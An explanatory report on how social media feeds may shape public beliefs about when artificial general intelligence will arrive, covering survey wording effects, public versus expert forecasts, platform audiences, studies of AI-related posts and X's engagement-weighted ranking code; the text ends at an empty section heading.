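# How social media platforms shape public beliefs about progress toward artificial general intelligence

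## What do people believe about AGI, and how could a platform change that?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other large companies are trying to build it, and specialists disagree widely about how close they are. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI ability, will arrive. An estimate of 2030 is a short timeline and 2090 is a long one, though many people think AGI will never arrive.

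Almost nobody can judge a timeline for AGI from their own experience. Trying a chatbot doesn't show whether a machine could run a research laboratory five years from now, so people rely on what others report and on what they suppose the experts think. People get much of both from social media. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, social media ranked among the top sources of information about AI, along with traditional news and science communicators. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) points out that expectations about timing can influence investment and educational choices, and that regulation becomes harder if the public expects dangerous systems much later or much sooner than the experts do.

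### How the wording moves the answer

There is no agreed test for AGI, so anyone who surveys the public has to choose a description, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Sometimes changing the label alone changes the answers. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* summarises a survey series called AIMS, which used nationally representative US samples in 2021 and 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports median predictions of 2 years for "artificial general intelligence", 5 years for "human-level artificial intelligence" and 5 years for "artificial superintelligence". These medians don't fit specialist usage, in which AGI and human-level AI mean nearly the same thing and superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people) should come later than either. Perhaps many respondents had never heard the term AGI and assumed it meant something like the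 chatbots they already knew, though medians cannot confirm that.

Longer descriptions have the same problem. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 survey of Americans, which includes GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, described machines that do "almost all" economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Fors Connolly and colleagues asked Swedes about computers or robots that can perform "all types of jobs" as well as humans. A respondent who thinks no machine will ever properly do one particular job, such as a priest's or a nursery teacher's, has to say no to the Swedish question but can still say yes to the American one. Wording affects AI researchers' answers too. In a 2023 survey that Fors Connolly and colleagues cite, researchers gave AI even odds of reaching the described level by 2047 when the question was about tasks, and by 2116 when it was about occupations.

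Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an even stricter definition: AGI must be on the market, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. One person could honestly expect AGI in two years under the loosest of these definitions and in 2050 under the strictest. Two people arguing online about dates twenty years apart may therefore agree about the technology and differ only in their definitions, which a short post rarely has room to include.

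### When the public expects it

Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When they combined the individual forecasts using the same method as an earlier survey of AI researchers, the public's forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026, and the researchers' gave a 50% chance by 2061. Americans with a computer science or engineering degree gave somewhat lower probabilities than the rest, with medians of 50% by 2028 and 73% by 2068.

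Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since the researchers had to imagine machines better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that this explains much, and cite a 2017 pilot in which a different sample, using a different definition, gave similar dates. The pilot is weaker evidence than they suggest, because its definition required only "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also far less demanding than the researchers' definition. In addition, 54% is close to the answer people give when they have no idea.

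The Swedish survey is more recent, and its results are very different. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 replied between June and October 2024. Respondents first said whether AI would lead to each of six scenarios, and only those who said yes to a scenario picked a time range for it.

| Scenario | Within 10 years | Later than 10 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
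| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Major improvement in standard of living | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| AI performing all jobs as well as humans | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

Nearly three in four Swedes rejected the scenario closest to AGI. The paper's abstract describes AGI as something respondents "projected beyond 20 years", but its figures don't support this. Of the 28% who expected machines to match people at every job, nearly half expected it within ten years, and only about one in five put it more than twenty years off. Swedish opinion seems to be split between a large group who say never and a small group who say fairly soon.

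The "never" group is probably too big, though, because the question offered only "will" and "will not". Someone who thinks the chance is 30% has to choose "will not" and is then counted as expecting it never to happen, whereas Zhang and Dafoe would have recorded the 30%. Oddly, more Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than machines that can do every job (28%). Either they pictured a machine that could outwit humanity but not do every physical job, which is a consistent view, or they answered each question without comparing the two. Three quarters of the people invited never replied, and quite possibly they were the ones who care least about AI.

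The most recent large US survey on when AGI-like systems will arrive comes from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works to steer AI away from extreme risks and wants strong rules on advanced AI. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), covers a Bryson Gillette survey of 2,000 adults that ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In that survey, 49% expected "expert-level" AI within two years and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five, while very few said never.

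Several features of the questionnaire would push those numbers up. Respondents read that multiple companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. If the questions came in the order in which Bryson Gillette reports them, people read all this before they gave a date. "Already exists" was also an answer option, and the 49% presumably includes people who chose it, though they weren't making a forecast.

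Three weeks later YouGov polled 1,770 US adults for Yahoo. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will keep improving without ever overtaking human intelligence. The two polls are hard to take at face value together, because if half the country expects superhuman AI within five years, 61% cannot also think it likely that AI will never surpass us. The simplest explanation is that many people have no settled timeline, so they form one from the question's wording and agree with most statements that sound reasonable. Such loosely held beliefs ought to be easy for a social media feed to change, but they are also so noisy that researchers would find the change hard to detect.

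The older finding that the public expects advanced AI sooner than experts do does not hold in general either. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a concrete task instead of using a phrase like "expert-level". The question was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median member of the public said 2037, later than the experts (2030) and the superforecasters (2028), who are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments.

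Nobody has a long run of answers to one unchanged AGI question. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) comes closest for the early chatbot years. It reports that 56% of Americans in 2023 and 55% in 2024 expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost unchanged in a year when the news was full of AI. The Future of Life Institute's later figure of 49% within two years doesn't show that expected timelines then shortened sharply, because the pollster, the definition and the answer options had all changed.

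### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

Talk about "what the public thinks of AI" usually runs together four things:

- what AI can do now;
- when AGI will arrive;
- how dangerous it will be;
- what governments and companies should do about it.

A person can hold any combination of beliefs about what AI can do now, what risks it poses, when AGI will arrive, and whether to regulate it. Someone may think today's chatbots are useless and still fear what AI could do in 2045, or may expect AGI next year and want no regulation.

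Most polls measure only opinions about danger and policy. The full questionnaire in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers how much US adults had heard about AI, how often they used it, whether its effect on the country and on thirteen areas of life would be good or bad, whether government had regulated it enough, and whether they would accept a data centre nearby. It has no questions about what AI can do now or when AGI might come. The figures that make headlines also measure opinions about danger and policy. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast. Either figure could rise because people think AGI is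 nearer, but it could equally rise because they dislike data centres or have lost a job.

Some polls measure what people believe AI can already do. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 30% of Americans rated AI a better thinker than the average college professor and 29% a worse one, but that question has no agreed correct answer. Bryson Gillette used a better measure, a 16-item test of AI's current abilities, on which 24% of adults scored high, 61% moderate and 15% low. Just under half were right about AI's ability to deceive people. In the 2024 polls by Dupont and colleagues, people thought AI was strongest at mathematics and weakest at sounding sympathetic, which was nearly the opposite of the truth about chatbots at the time. The correct answers to such questions change with every generation of models, so a respondent can become right or wrong without changing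 their mind.

Some survey questions combine beliefs about current AI with beliefs about its future. In a YouGov question published on Our World in Data, US adults choose whether most robots are already more intelligent than humans, will be able to become so, or never will. Someone who thinks robots will overtake humans in 2028 gives the same answer as someone who expects it in 2150.

There is evidence that the four can vary separately. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate short scenarios from a list of 71 separately for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the developments more likely than the public did but less risky, so stronger belief in rapid progress did not go with greater fear of it. In the Swedish survey, education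 predicted whether people were optimistic about AI's effects but had no significant correlation with any of the dates they gave.

The beliefs are still related. Among Americans who scored high on the Bryson Gillette test, 86% thought somebody would develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to see loss of control as a reason not to build superhuman AI (77% against 52%). So a post that only shows what a model can do today might change when a viewer expects AGI, and through that the viewer's politics, but a study would have to measure each belief to test this.

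### From a post to a belief

Most social media users read posts in a feed, a scrolling stream of posts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, a program chooses and orders posts by predicting what the user will respond to. Platforms call these responses engagement, which includes likes, replies, reposts, clicks and time spent watching.

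Suppose a user follows 300 accounts that together publish 900 posts a day, and has time to read 60. A chronological feed shows the posts published shortly before the user opened the app. An algorithmic feed might start with a fourteen-hour-old post from a stranger claiming that AGI is two years away, because the algorithm predicts that this user will stop to argue. The chronological feed is also biased, since an account that posts forty times a day takes up forty times as much space as an account that posts once.

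For a platform to change what someone believes about AGI, a whole series of things has to happen:

1. Someone posts a claim about AI. It may be a video of a new model, a forecast, or a complaint that the forecasts are hype.
2. A feed selects the claim, and leaves out others that the user might have seen in its place.
3. The user sees it. Platforms publish counts of views, but a view records that a post was on a screen, and says nothing of whether anyone read it.
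4. The user draws a conclusion. This can be about the world ("AI can do that now") or about other people ("all the researchers think it's close"). What a person thinks experts believe is their perceived consensus, and it can be some way off from what experts say when surveyed.
5. The user's own belief changes, or it does not.

Evidence about one step is weak evidence about the next. A post with ten million views may have persuaded no one. An experiment in which people shorten their AGI timelines after reading a forecast shows that such a message can persuade its readers, but not whether any feed would have shown it to them.

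The effects also shrink between exposure and belief. Suppose a change to the algorithm shows posts about imminent AGI to an additional 30% of users, and a third of them take the posts in and bring their estimate forward by three years. That is a large change for those readers, but the average across all users moves by only 0.3 × ⅓ × 3 = 0.3 years, or less than four months. This is too small to detect in a survey whose answers shift by decades when the wording changes.

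A changed answer also doesn't prove much without a comparison group. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. But the correlation between a person's two answers was only 0.64, so many people had changed their answers in directions that largely cancelled out. Opinion on a more tangible matter did shift overall, with opposition to a local data centre rising from 49% to 61% in the same four months.

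Platforms also compete with older influences, such as films. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that when Pew asked Americans to describe the risks of AI in their own words, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The ideas in those films were circulating decades before social media.

### Influence and error

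When social media changes someone's estimate of when AGI will arrive, the new estimate may be more accurate or less. AI has improved so quickly that someone who formed a picture of it in 2023 and never looked again is badly wrong by now, and new results in their feed may be the only thing that corrects them. But the feed can also show them a staged demonstration or a salesman's forecast, and leave them expecting far too much.

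People often underestimate AI progress, and experts do too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022 AI researchers did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they moved the date to 2025, though models could arguably do it already. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The public's median forecast was 3 hours and the experts' was 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If a panel member saw that result in their feed and raised their forecast, social media would have made it more accurate.

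In 2024, 51% of Americans told Dupont and colleagues that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and Quinnipiac University (2026) found a slight majority saying the same in March 2026. Yam reports that 36% of Pew's respondents thought people make AI out to be a smaller deal than it is, while 21% thought people make it out to be a bigger one.

Distance from expert opinion is also a poor measure of error, because expert opinion changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. An American who predicted 2045 would have been 15 years away from the researchers' median in 2022 and only two years away in 2023, without changing their prediction. The same review notes that no expert has a track record on AGI itself, since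 it has yet to arrive by any strict definition, so nobody can judge a timeline right or wrong today. Beliefs about what AI can do now can be checked, and a researcher who wants to know whether a feed misinforms people, and not just whether it changes their beliefs, has to start with those.

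## Who talks about AI progress online, and who is listening?

Researchers studying what people say about AI online have often collected posts from Twitter (now X) or Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums called subreddits. Most US adults use neither. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026, 18% said they ever use X and 25% Reddit, compared with 84% for YouTube and 70% for Facebook.

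### The audience of each platform

The table shows the percentage of each group that ever uses each platform, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of all adults who regularly get news there. That column comes from Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), a survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026. The party columns include people who only lean towards a party.

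| Platform | All adults | Aged 18–29 / 65 and over | Men / women | High school or less / college graduates | Republicans / Democrats | Regularly get news there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 84 | 95 / 65 | 85 / 83 | 77 / 90 | 84 / 86 | 34 |
| TikTok | 37 | 65 / 11 | 31 / 43 | 43 / 28 | 33 / 42 | 20 |
| LinkedIn | 31 | 41 / 13 | 32 / 30 | 13 / 51 | 29 / 34 | 6 |
| Reddit | 25 | 40 / 6 | 27 / 23 | 12 / 36 | 20 / 32 | 9 |
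| X | 18 | 31 / 7 | 23 / 14 | 14 / 22 | 20 / 19 | 10 |
| Bluesky | 4 (in 2025) | – | – | – | – | 1 |

X has a young and mostly male audience, and the gap between the sexes is wider for news, which 15% of men regularly get there, compared with 6% of women. Reddit's news audience is also two-thirds male. TikTok's audience leans towards women and people without degrees. LinkedIn use varies most by education, though few of its users go there for news. Pew's tables don't cover occupation. Income is the closest measure they include, and 24% of people earning $100,000 or more use X, compared with 14% of those earning under $30,000.

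According to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use X in 2023 (26% against 20%), but by 2025 the order had reversed (19% against 24%). The 2026 figures are almost level. These figures include everyone who ever uses X, but only 10% of adults opened it daily in early 2025. They also don't show which party's supporters write the posts.

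The pattern is similar outside the United States. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) finds that an average of 54% of people across 48 countries and territories get news from social media and video networks, slightly more than from television or from news organisations' own sites. Facebook leads with 43%, followed by YouTube (34%), Instagram (26%) and TikTok (20%). Press Gazette notes that, in the same survey, news use is growing on YouTube and TikTok and stagnating on X. In the US, the share of adults who regularly get news on X has fallen from 15% in 2020, when it was called Twitter, to 10% now.

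So a claim about AGI that stays on X can reach only a small part of the public. Other people will see it only if a journalist writes about it or someone turns it into a YouTube video or TikTok clip. The news figures may understate how many people see such clips, because respondents decide for themselves what counts as news and may not include a podcast guest's prediction of AGI by 2028.

### Where researchers and journalists post

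It is harder to say where the experts are. Many academics have taken up Bluesky, a smaller platform that works much as Twitter used to. Times Higher Education's *X’s dominance ‘over’ as Bluesky becomes new hub for research* (2025) reports an analysis by the company Digital Science, which found that March 2025 was the first month in which Bluesky had more posts linking to research published that year than X did. X still had many more posts about research overall. A few months later, another study found that Bluesky matched X for engagement with research, according to Times Higher Education's *X’s Altmetric hegemony ‘ending’, with Bluesky ‘clear alternative’* (2025).

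Scientists who moved from X to Bluesky seem happy with the change. *Scientists say X (formerly Twitter) has lost its professional edge* (Dolan, 2025) summarises a survey of more than 800 researchers and science communicators, many of whom found Bluesky better for networking and outreach. But the survey was open only to people who had used Twitter and now used Bluesky. It excluded scientists who had stayed only on X or given up on both, so it can't be used to estimate how many have moved.

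Some scientists stayed on X deliberately. The Transmitter quotes a November 2024 post by Surya Ganguli, a Stanford researcher who works on neuroscience and AI. Ganguli argued that scientists had to defend research funding to the people questioning it on X, not to "the choir in our beautiful blue bubble" on Bluesky.

The closest evidence on journalists is a Pew study of 500 "news influencers", people who regularly post about current events and have at least 100,000 followers on a major platform. The Star's *Bluesky is making progress, but X remains dominant among news influencers* (2025) reports that 43% of them had Bluesky accounts by early 2025, up from 21% before the US election of November 2024. The vast majority still posted on X, and those who joined Bluesky did so more or less as a backup.

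None of these figures separates AI researchers from other scholars. AI researchers may well have moved less than, say, neuroscientists, because many of them work for companies that announce products on X. If university researchers left and company researchers stayed, X users would now see a narrower range of expert opinion than Twitter users did in 2022. Checking this would require a count of AI researchers by employer and platform.

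### How unequal posting is

Most users of a platform post very little, and a small number post a great deal. The clearest figures for posts about AI come from *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023), which covers 5.1 million English-language tweets from January 2019 to March 2023 that mentioned ChatGPT, Midjourney or another tool that generates text, images or code. About 1.5 million accounts wrote these tweets, and roughly nine in ten of those accounts wrote five or fewer.

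At the other extreme, a detection program flagged 13,315 accounts as probable bots. These were 0.9% of the accounts but wrote 872,893 tweets, or 17% of the total. They averaged about 66 tweets each, compared with three for everyone else. Many of these accounts were presumably automated, so this figure is at best a rough guide to how unequally humans post. But the program only gives each account a score, and a person who tweets about ChatGPT all day can score much like a bot.

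Reddit's forums also differ in how many comments each participant writes. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, collected 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits. In r/technology, a general forum, 1,864 people wrote 2,440 comments, an average of 1.3 each. In r/aiwars, where people argue about AI art, 249 people wrote 1,227 comments, an average of nearly five each. A fifth of all the comments came from r/singularity, the largest source, which is a forum for people interested in the idea that technology will soon advance beyond human control or understanding. Those comments were written by 2,674 of the more than 955,000 members the forum had at the time.

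Treating a collection of posts as a poll counts some people many times and leaves most people out. To correct for the repetition, Miyazaki and colleagues averaged each user's tweets first and then averaged across users, so that a person with 200 tweets counted as much as a person with one. They had no way to count people who hadn't tweeted about AI, who probably differ from those who had. People with no settled view on when AGI will arrive, who may be a large part of the public, have little reason to post about it, unlike members of r/singularity.

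### Three early studies of what people posted

Several research teams have used software to classify large numbers of posts about AI. Three of the studies cover 2017 and the months around ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their data is old now, but the problems the researchers ran into still apply.

In *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) compared ordinary Twitter users with experts. The ordinary users were 33,000 people who tweeted with hashtags such as #ai or #bigdata in February 2017. To find experts, the researchers started from 100 known ones, looked at whom those people followed, and kept accounts whose profiles used AI vocabulary and didn't mention politics, business or news. This produced 9,851 "experts", about a third of whom worked in industry. They then compared the two groups using LIWC, a program that counts words associated with particular emotions and ways of thinking.

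Experts and ordinary users both used more positive words than negative ones in their tweets. Experts scored higher than ordinary users on both positive words (3.25 against 0.82) and negative words (0.60 against 0.25). Manikonda and Kambhampati stress that the experts were more negative, but one could just as fairly call them more positive, because their ratio of positive to negative words was more than five to one, compared with a little over three to one for ordinary users. The most common subject among ordinary users was the effect of automation on the future (37% of tweets), while among experts it was the technical work of building AI systems (25%).

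An earlier version of the same paper shows how much the results depend on who counts as an expert. That version, *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017), took its experts from an IBM list of 30 "AI influencers", which included Elon Musk and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Only 35% of the experts' tweets were retweeted at least once, compared with 63% of ordinary users' tweets, and the paper concluded that ordinary users' tweets spread more. With 9,851 experts instead of 30, 72% of experts' tweets were retweeted at least once, compared with 69% of other users' tweets.

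Neither result is solid. In the earlier version, experts' tweets averaged 40 retweets and ordinary users' averaged 19, but a few very popular tweets raised the experts' average, so whether their tweets "spread more" depends on the measure. In the later version, the median tweet in both groups had no retweets, which is impossible if about 70% of tweets had at least one.

Miyazaki and colleagues wanted to know which occupations were talking about generative AI, and how they felt about it. After removing bots and irrelevant tweets they had 3.1 million tweets from 1.1 million users. They searched users' profiles for job titles, kept the 30 most common, and calculated what they call relative presence:

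relative presence = (occupation's share of users tweeting about generative AI) ÷ (occupation's share of users in a random sample of tweets)

A value above 1 means that people in that job turned up more often in tweets about generative AI than on Twitter generally. Nearly every occupation scored above 1, including lawyers, teachers and salespeople, and only streamers fell below it. Miyazaki and colleagues take this as a sign of wide interest. But the shares have to add up to 100%, so people who listed none of these jobs must have been underrepresented, and the conversation about AI leaned towards people who use Twitter under a professional identity.

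The team measured feelings with a language model that labels each tweet positive, neutral or negative. Most occupations were more positive about generative AI than they were in their usual tweets. Illustrators were by far the most negative, mainly because companies had trained image generators on artists' work without permission. People in jobs more exposed to AI tended to be more positive, with a correlation of 0.71 on one measure of exposure. Without the illustrators, that correlation drops to 0.47 and is no longer statistically significant. On another measure of exposure, the correlation was weak even with illustrators included.

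In a random sample of tweets with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence, the average tone became sharply more positive in early 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. When Miyazaki and colleagues split the tweets by topic, they found that almost all of the change came from crypto tweets, in which promoters had attached a popular hashtag to their own product. The change in the average was therefore weak evidence that people were warming to AI. Apart from the names of AI tools, the words most typical of AI tweets after ChatGPT's release included "memecoins" and "binance", the name of a cryptocurrency exchange.

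Qi and colleagues studied Reddit comments from 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release, to 8 June 2023. They used a program to group the comments by shared vocabulary into 232 topics, which they then named. The largest topic was whether AI could be conscious or truly intelligent (1,488 comments). One topic, "AGI and GPT Models", was directly about AGI and had 701 comments, or 2% of the sample. Comments on that topic were more often positive than negative, while those on consciousness and on job losses were more often negative.

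Qi and colleagues also report that technology forums were more polarised about AI than other forums. That comparison is weak, because it rests on ten subreddits, and the three "non-tech" ones were r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex. r/Futurology is about future technology, and r/slatestarcodex formed around a blog whose readers were arguing about superintelligence years before ChatGPT, so neither is a good source for the views of people uninterested in technology. The topic names can also be misleading. The leading topic in r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky stock trading, was "AI in Gaming and Strategy", whose typical words include "game", "play" and "win". Traders use those words about the stock market, so the discussions under that label may have little to do with games.

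### Who passes on information about AI

Classified posts reveal something about the people who write them but little about why they do it. *Who shares about AI?* (Kirkpatrick, Boyd and Hmielowski, 2025) approached this question through a survey of 567 US adults in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. People who had seen more about AI in the media were more likely to share information about it online. The statistical model suggests that more exposure went with a feeling that AI's effects were close to one's own life, which went with higher expectations of what AI could do, which in turn went with sharing. The link was stronger among people who thought new technology was changing society.

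The data come from a single survey, so the order of events is an assumption. People who already expected a lot from AI may have both sought out and shared stories about it. But if seeing AI stories does make people more enthusiastic, and enthusiasts share more of them, their followers would see more stories, and some would become enthusiastic and share more in turn. Sceptics would be underrepresented among the people sharing.

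Worry can also make people more willing to share stories about AI. University of Florida's *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing* describes an earlier study by the same three researchers, which looked at stories about AI's effects on the economy. Stories that outlined effects on society as a whole felt relevant to readers, which made them more concerned, and more concerned readers were more willing to share the story. Together, the two studies suggest that people with high hopes and people with strong fears both pass stories on, while people with moderate expectations mostly don't. Both studies concern information about AI in general, and neither measured how soon people expected AGI.

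### What software misses in a post

Bots are a problem for every study of this kind. Miyazaki and colleagues ran the bot detector only on accounts with more than five tweets, so bots that tweeted about AI less often stayed in the data. At the cut-off score they used for both groups, the program flagged 10% of the active accounts in their generative AI collection and 31% of those in their random samples. A different cut-off would have given different figures. Language models have since made it cheap to run thousands of accounts that write like people, so bots are harder to detect now than they were in 2023.

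Data has become harder to get. Miyazaki and colleagues collected tweets through a service that Twitter offered free to academics and withdrew in 2023. Repeating the study on X today would require a large budget or the company's cooperation.

The classifiers also make many mistakes. Researchers usually measure their accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of posts labelled negative that really are negative with the share of negative posts that the classifier finds, and likewise for the other labels. A perfect score is 1. The Twitter model scored 0.77 on the team's very small test of 99 tweets. The Reddit team used the model behind the original ChatGPT, which scored 0.70 on 200 comments. Humans also find the task hard. The two researchers who labelled those comments by hand often disagreed.

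Random labelling mistakes make real differences look smaller. Suppose that 60% of posts in one forum are negative and 40% in another, and that a program mislabels a quarter of all posts in each direction. The measured shares will be 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 55% and 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 45%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. Mistakes that lean one way distort the results more, and sarcasm is the obvious cause. A program could easily label "Wow, AGI by Christmas, can't wait" as enthusiasm when the writer was mocking the person who predicted it. If sceptics are sarcastic more often than believers, the program will count many sceptics as enthusiasts.

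Even a perfect classifier of positive and negative posts would not show when people expect AGI, since they can welcome or fear it on any timeline. The 701 Reddit comments about AGI leaned positive, but the commenters could have expected it in 2025, in 2060 or never. Finding out would require reading the comments for dates or other stated expectations, and many comments would contain none.

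## How do feeds decide which claims about AI people see?

Most social media posts reach very few people. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) used a collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. The median post had 17 views, but a few posts had such large audiences that the mean was 2,108. If posts about AI follow the same pattern, the claims about AGI that people see depend heavily on which few posts a platform spreads.

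X's feed is the easiest to study because the company published much of its ranking code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and newer versions in 2026. YouTube and Facebook reach far more people and also rank posts by predicted engagement, but outsiders know much less about how they do it.

### From 1,500 candidates to one feed

X calls its algorithmic feed "For You" and its chronological feed "Following". In the 2023 version, the program went through four steps each time a user opened For You:

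1. **Gathering.** It collected about 1,500 posts, roughly half from accounts the user followed and half from strangers. It found the strangers' posts through the user's wider network and through communities of users with similar interests.
2. **Predicting.** A simple model cut the pool down. A neural network then took several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement, and estimated how likely this user was to like the post, repost it, reply to it, or react in some other way, including badly.
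3. **Combining.** It multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results.
4. **Filtering.** It removed posts the user should not see, such as those from blocked accounts, and spread out posts by the same author.

The third step is a weighted sum. If *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction and *w* is its weight, then

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

The 2023 weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. No term in the sum measures whether the post is true.

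Here is a hypothetical example. One post reports that a new model completed 62% of the tasks in some test, up from 55%, and explains what the test leaves out. The program predicts that a certain user has a 4% chance of liking it, a 0.5% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. Another post announces that AGI has arrived and that most office workers will be unemployed by next summer. The same user is less likely to like this one (3%), but a little more likely to repost it (0.8%) and four times as likely to reply (2%), probably to object. Leaving out all other reactions, the scores are:

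- measured post: 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.005 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.0925
- sweeping claim: 0.5 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.008 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.293

The sweeping claim scores about three times as high, and nearly all of its score comes from replies, so the result depends on the weight given to replies. X has since cut that weight to 5, according to Li and Gao. The next table changes only the reply weight and keeps the other two weights at their 2023 values.

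| Weight of a reply | Measured post | Sweeping claim | Sweeping ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0.0925 | 0.293 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.123 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.9 |

The feed uses scores only to put posts in order, so a post that scores three times as high as another won't necessarily get three times as many views. If the user's other candidate posts all score below 0.09, both posts will appear near the top. If the others all score above 0.3, the user may see neither.

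The example also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that sweeping claims provoke replies. Li and Gao found that, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for posts linking to unreliable news sites and 46% for posts linking to mainstream ones. If exaggerated claims about AI behave like unreliable news, they will collect likes and reposts instead. A sweeping claim with predicted rates of 6% for likes, 1.5% for reposts and 0.2% for replies would score only 0.072 under the 2023 weights, which is less than the measured post. AGI claims could well differ from election rumours, since people enjoy arguing about them, but testing this would require counting the replies.

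Predictions also differ between users. The same announcement could score high for a programmer who argues about AI every evening and close to zero for a nurse who has never replied to a stranger. Messing points out in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that the engagement a post gets soon after publication affects how far it spreads later. A reader can react to "AGI is here" in two seconds, but reading a benchmark carefully takes longer than most people spend on a post.

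### What X changed in 2026

X published a new version of its code on 20 January 2026. Musk promised to update it every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new version still adds up weighted predictions, but they now come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. According to X's list of changes, the May update added more information about each user, such as followed topics and which accounts follow each other. In July, X began prioritizing posts from people the user follows who also follow the user back (Hutchinson, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, 2026).

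The most informative release came in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that on 13 August X added the weights it actually uses and the code that limits the visibility of posts. One of those weights, the subject of the headline, made copying a post's link to pass it on count 40 times as much as a like. X also began testing a tool that shows people any labels on their account or posts that might limit their reach. Social Media Today quotes a statement in which X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair".

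The weights have kept changing. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, described the early December version in a thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. He reports that a like is now worth 0.708, a reply between people who follow each other 20, and pressing "not interested" minus 55.72. On those figures, a 0.1 percentage point rise in the predicted chance of "not interested" cancels a rise of nearly eight points in the predicted chance of a like. This could reduce the reach of sweeping AI claims if many people are tired of them.

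Mick also describes labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. A post with the reply label would get no points for predicted replies. In the hypothetical example, the sweeping claim would then score 0.023, less than half of the measured post's 0.050 at a reply weight of 5. But the public code lacks the setting that turns this on, so Mick could not confirm that X uses it. His thread is also an outsider's reading of the code, which is much weaker evidence than a test of what the feed shows. A label for "reply if you agree" posts may also miss a claim that gets thousands of replies without asking for them.

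Even complete code would not show which claims about AGI a feed favours, so researchers have to examine feeds themselves. The code shows how much a reply counts towards a post's ranking, but not how many replies the model predicts for a post about AGI, because the model learned that from users' past behaviour. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* makes this criticism of the 2026 release, arguing that preferences people could once look for in the code are now inside a trained model.

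### Measuring amplification

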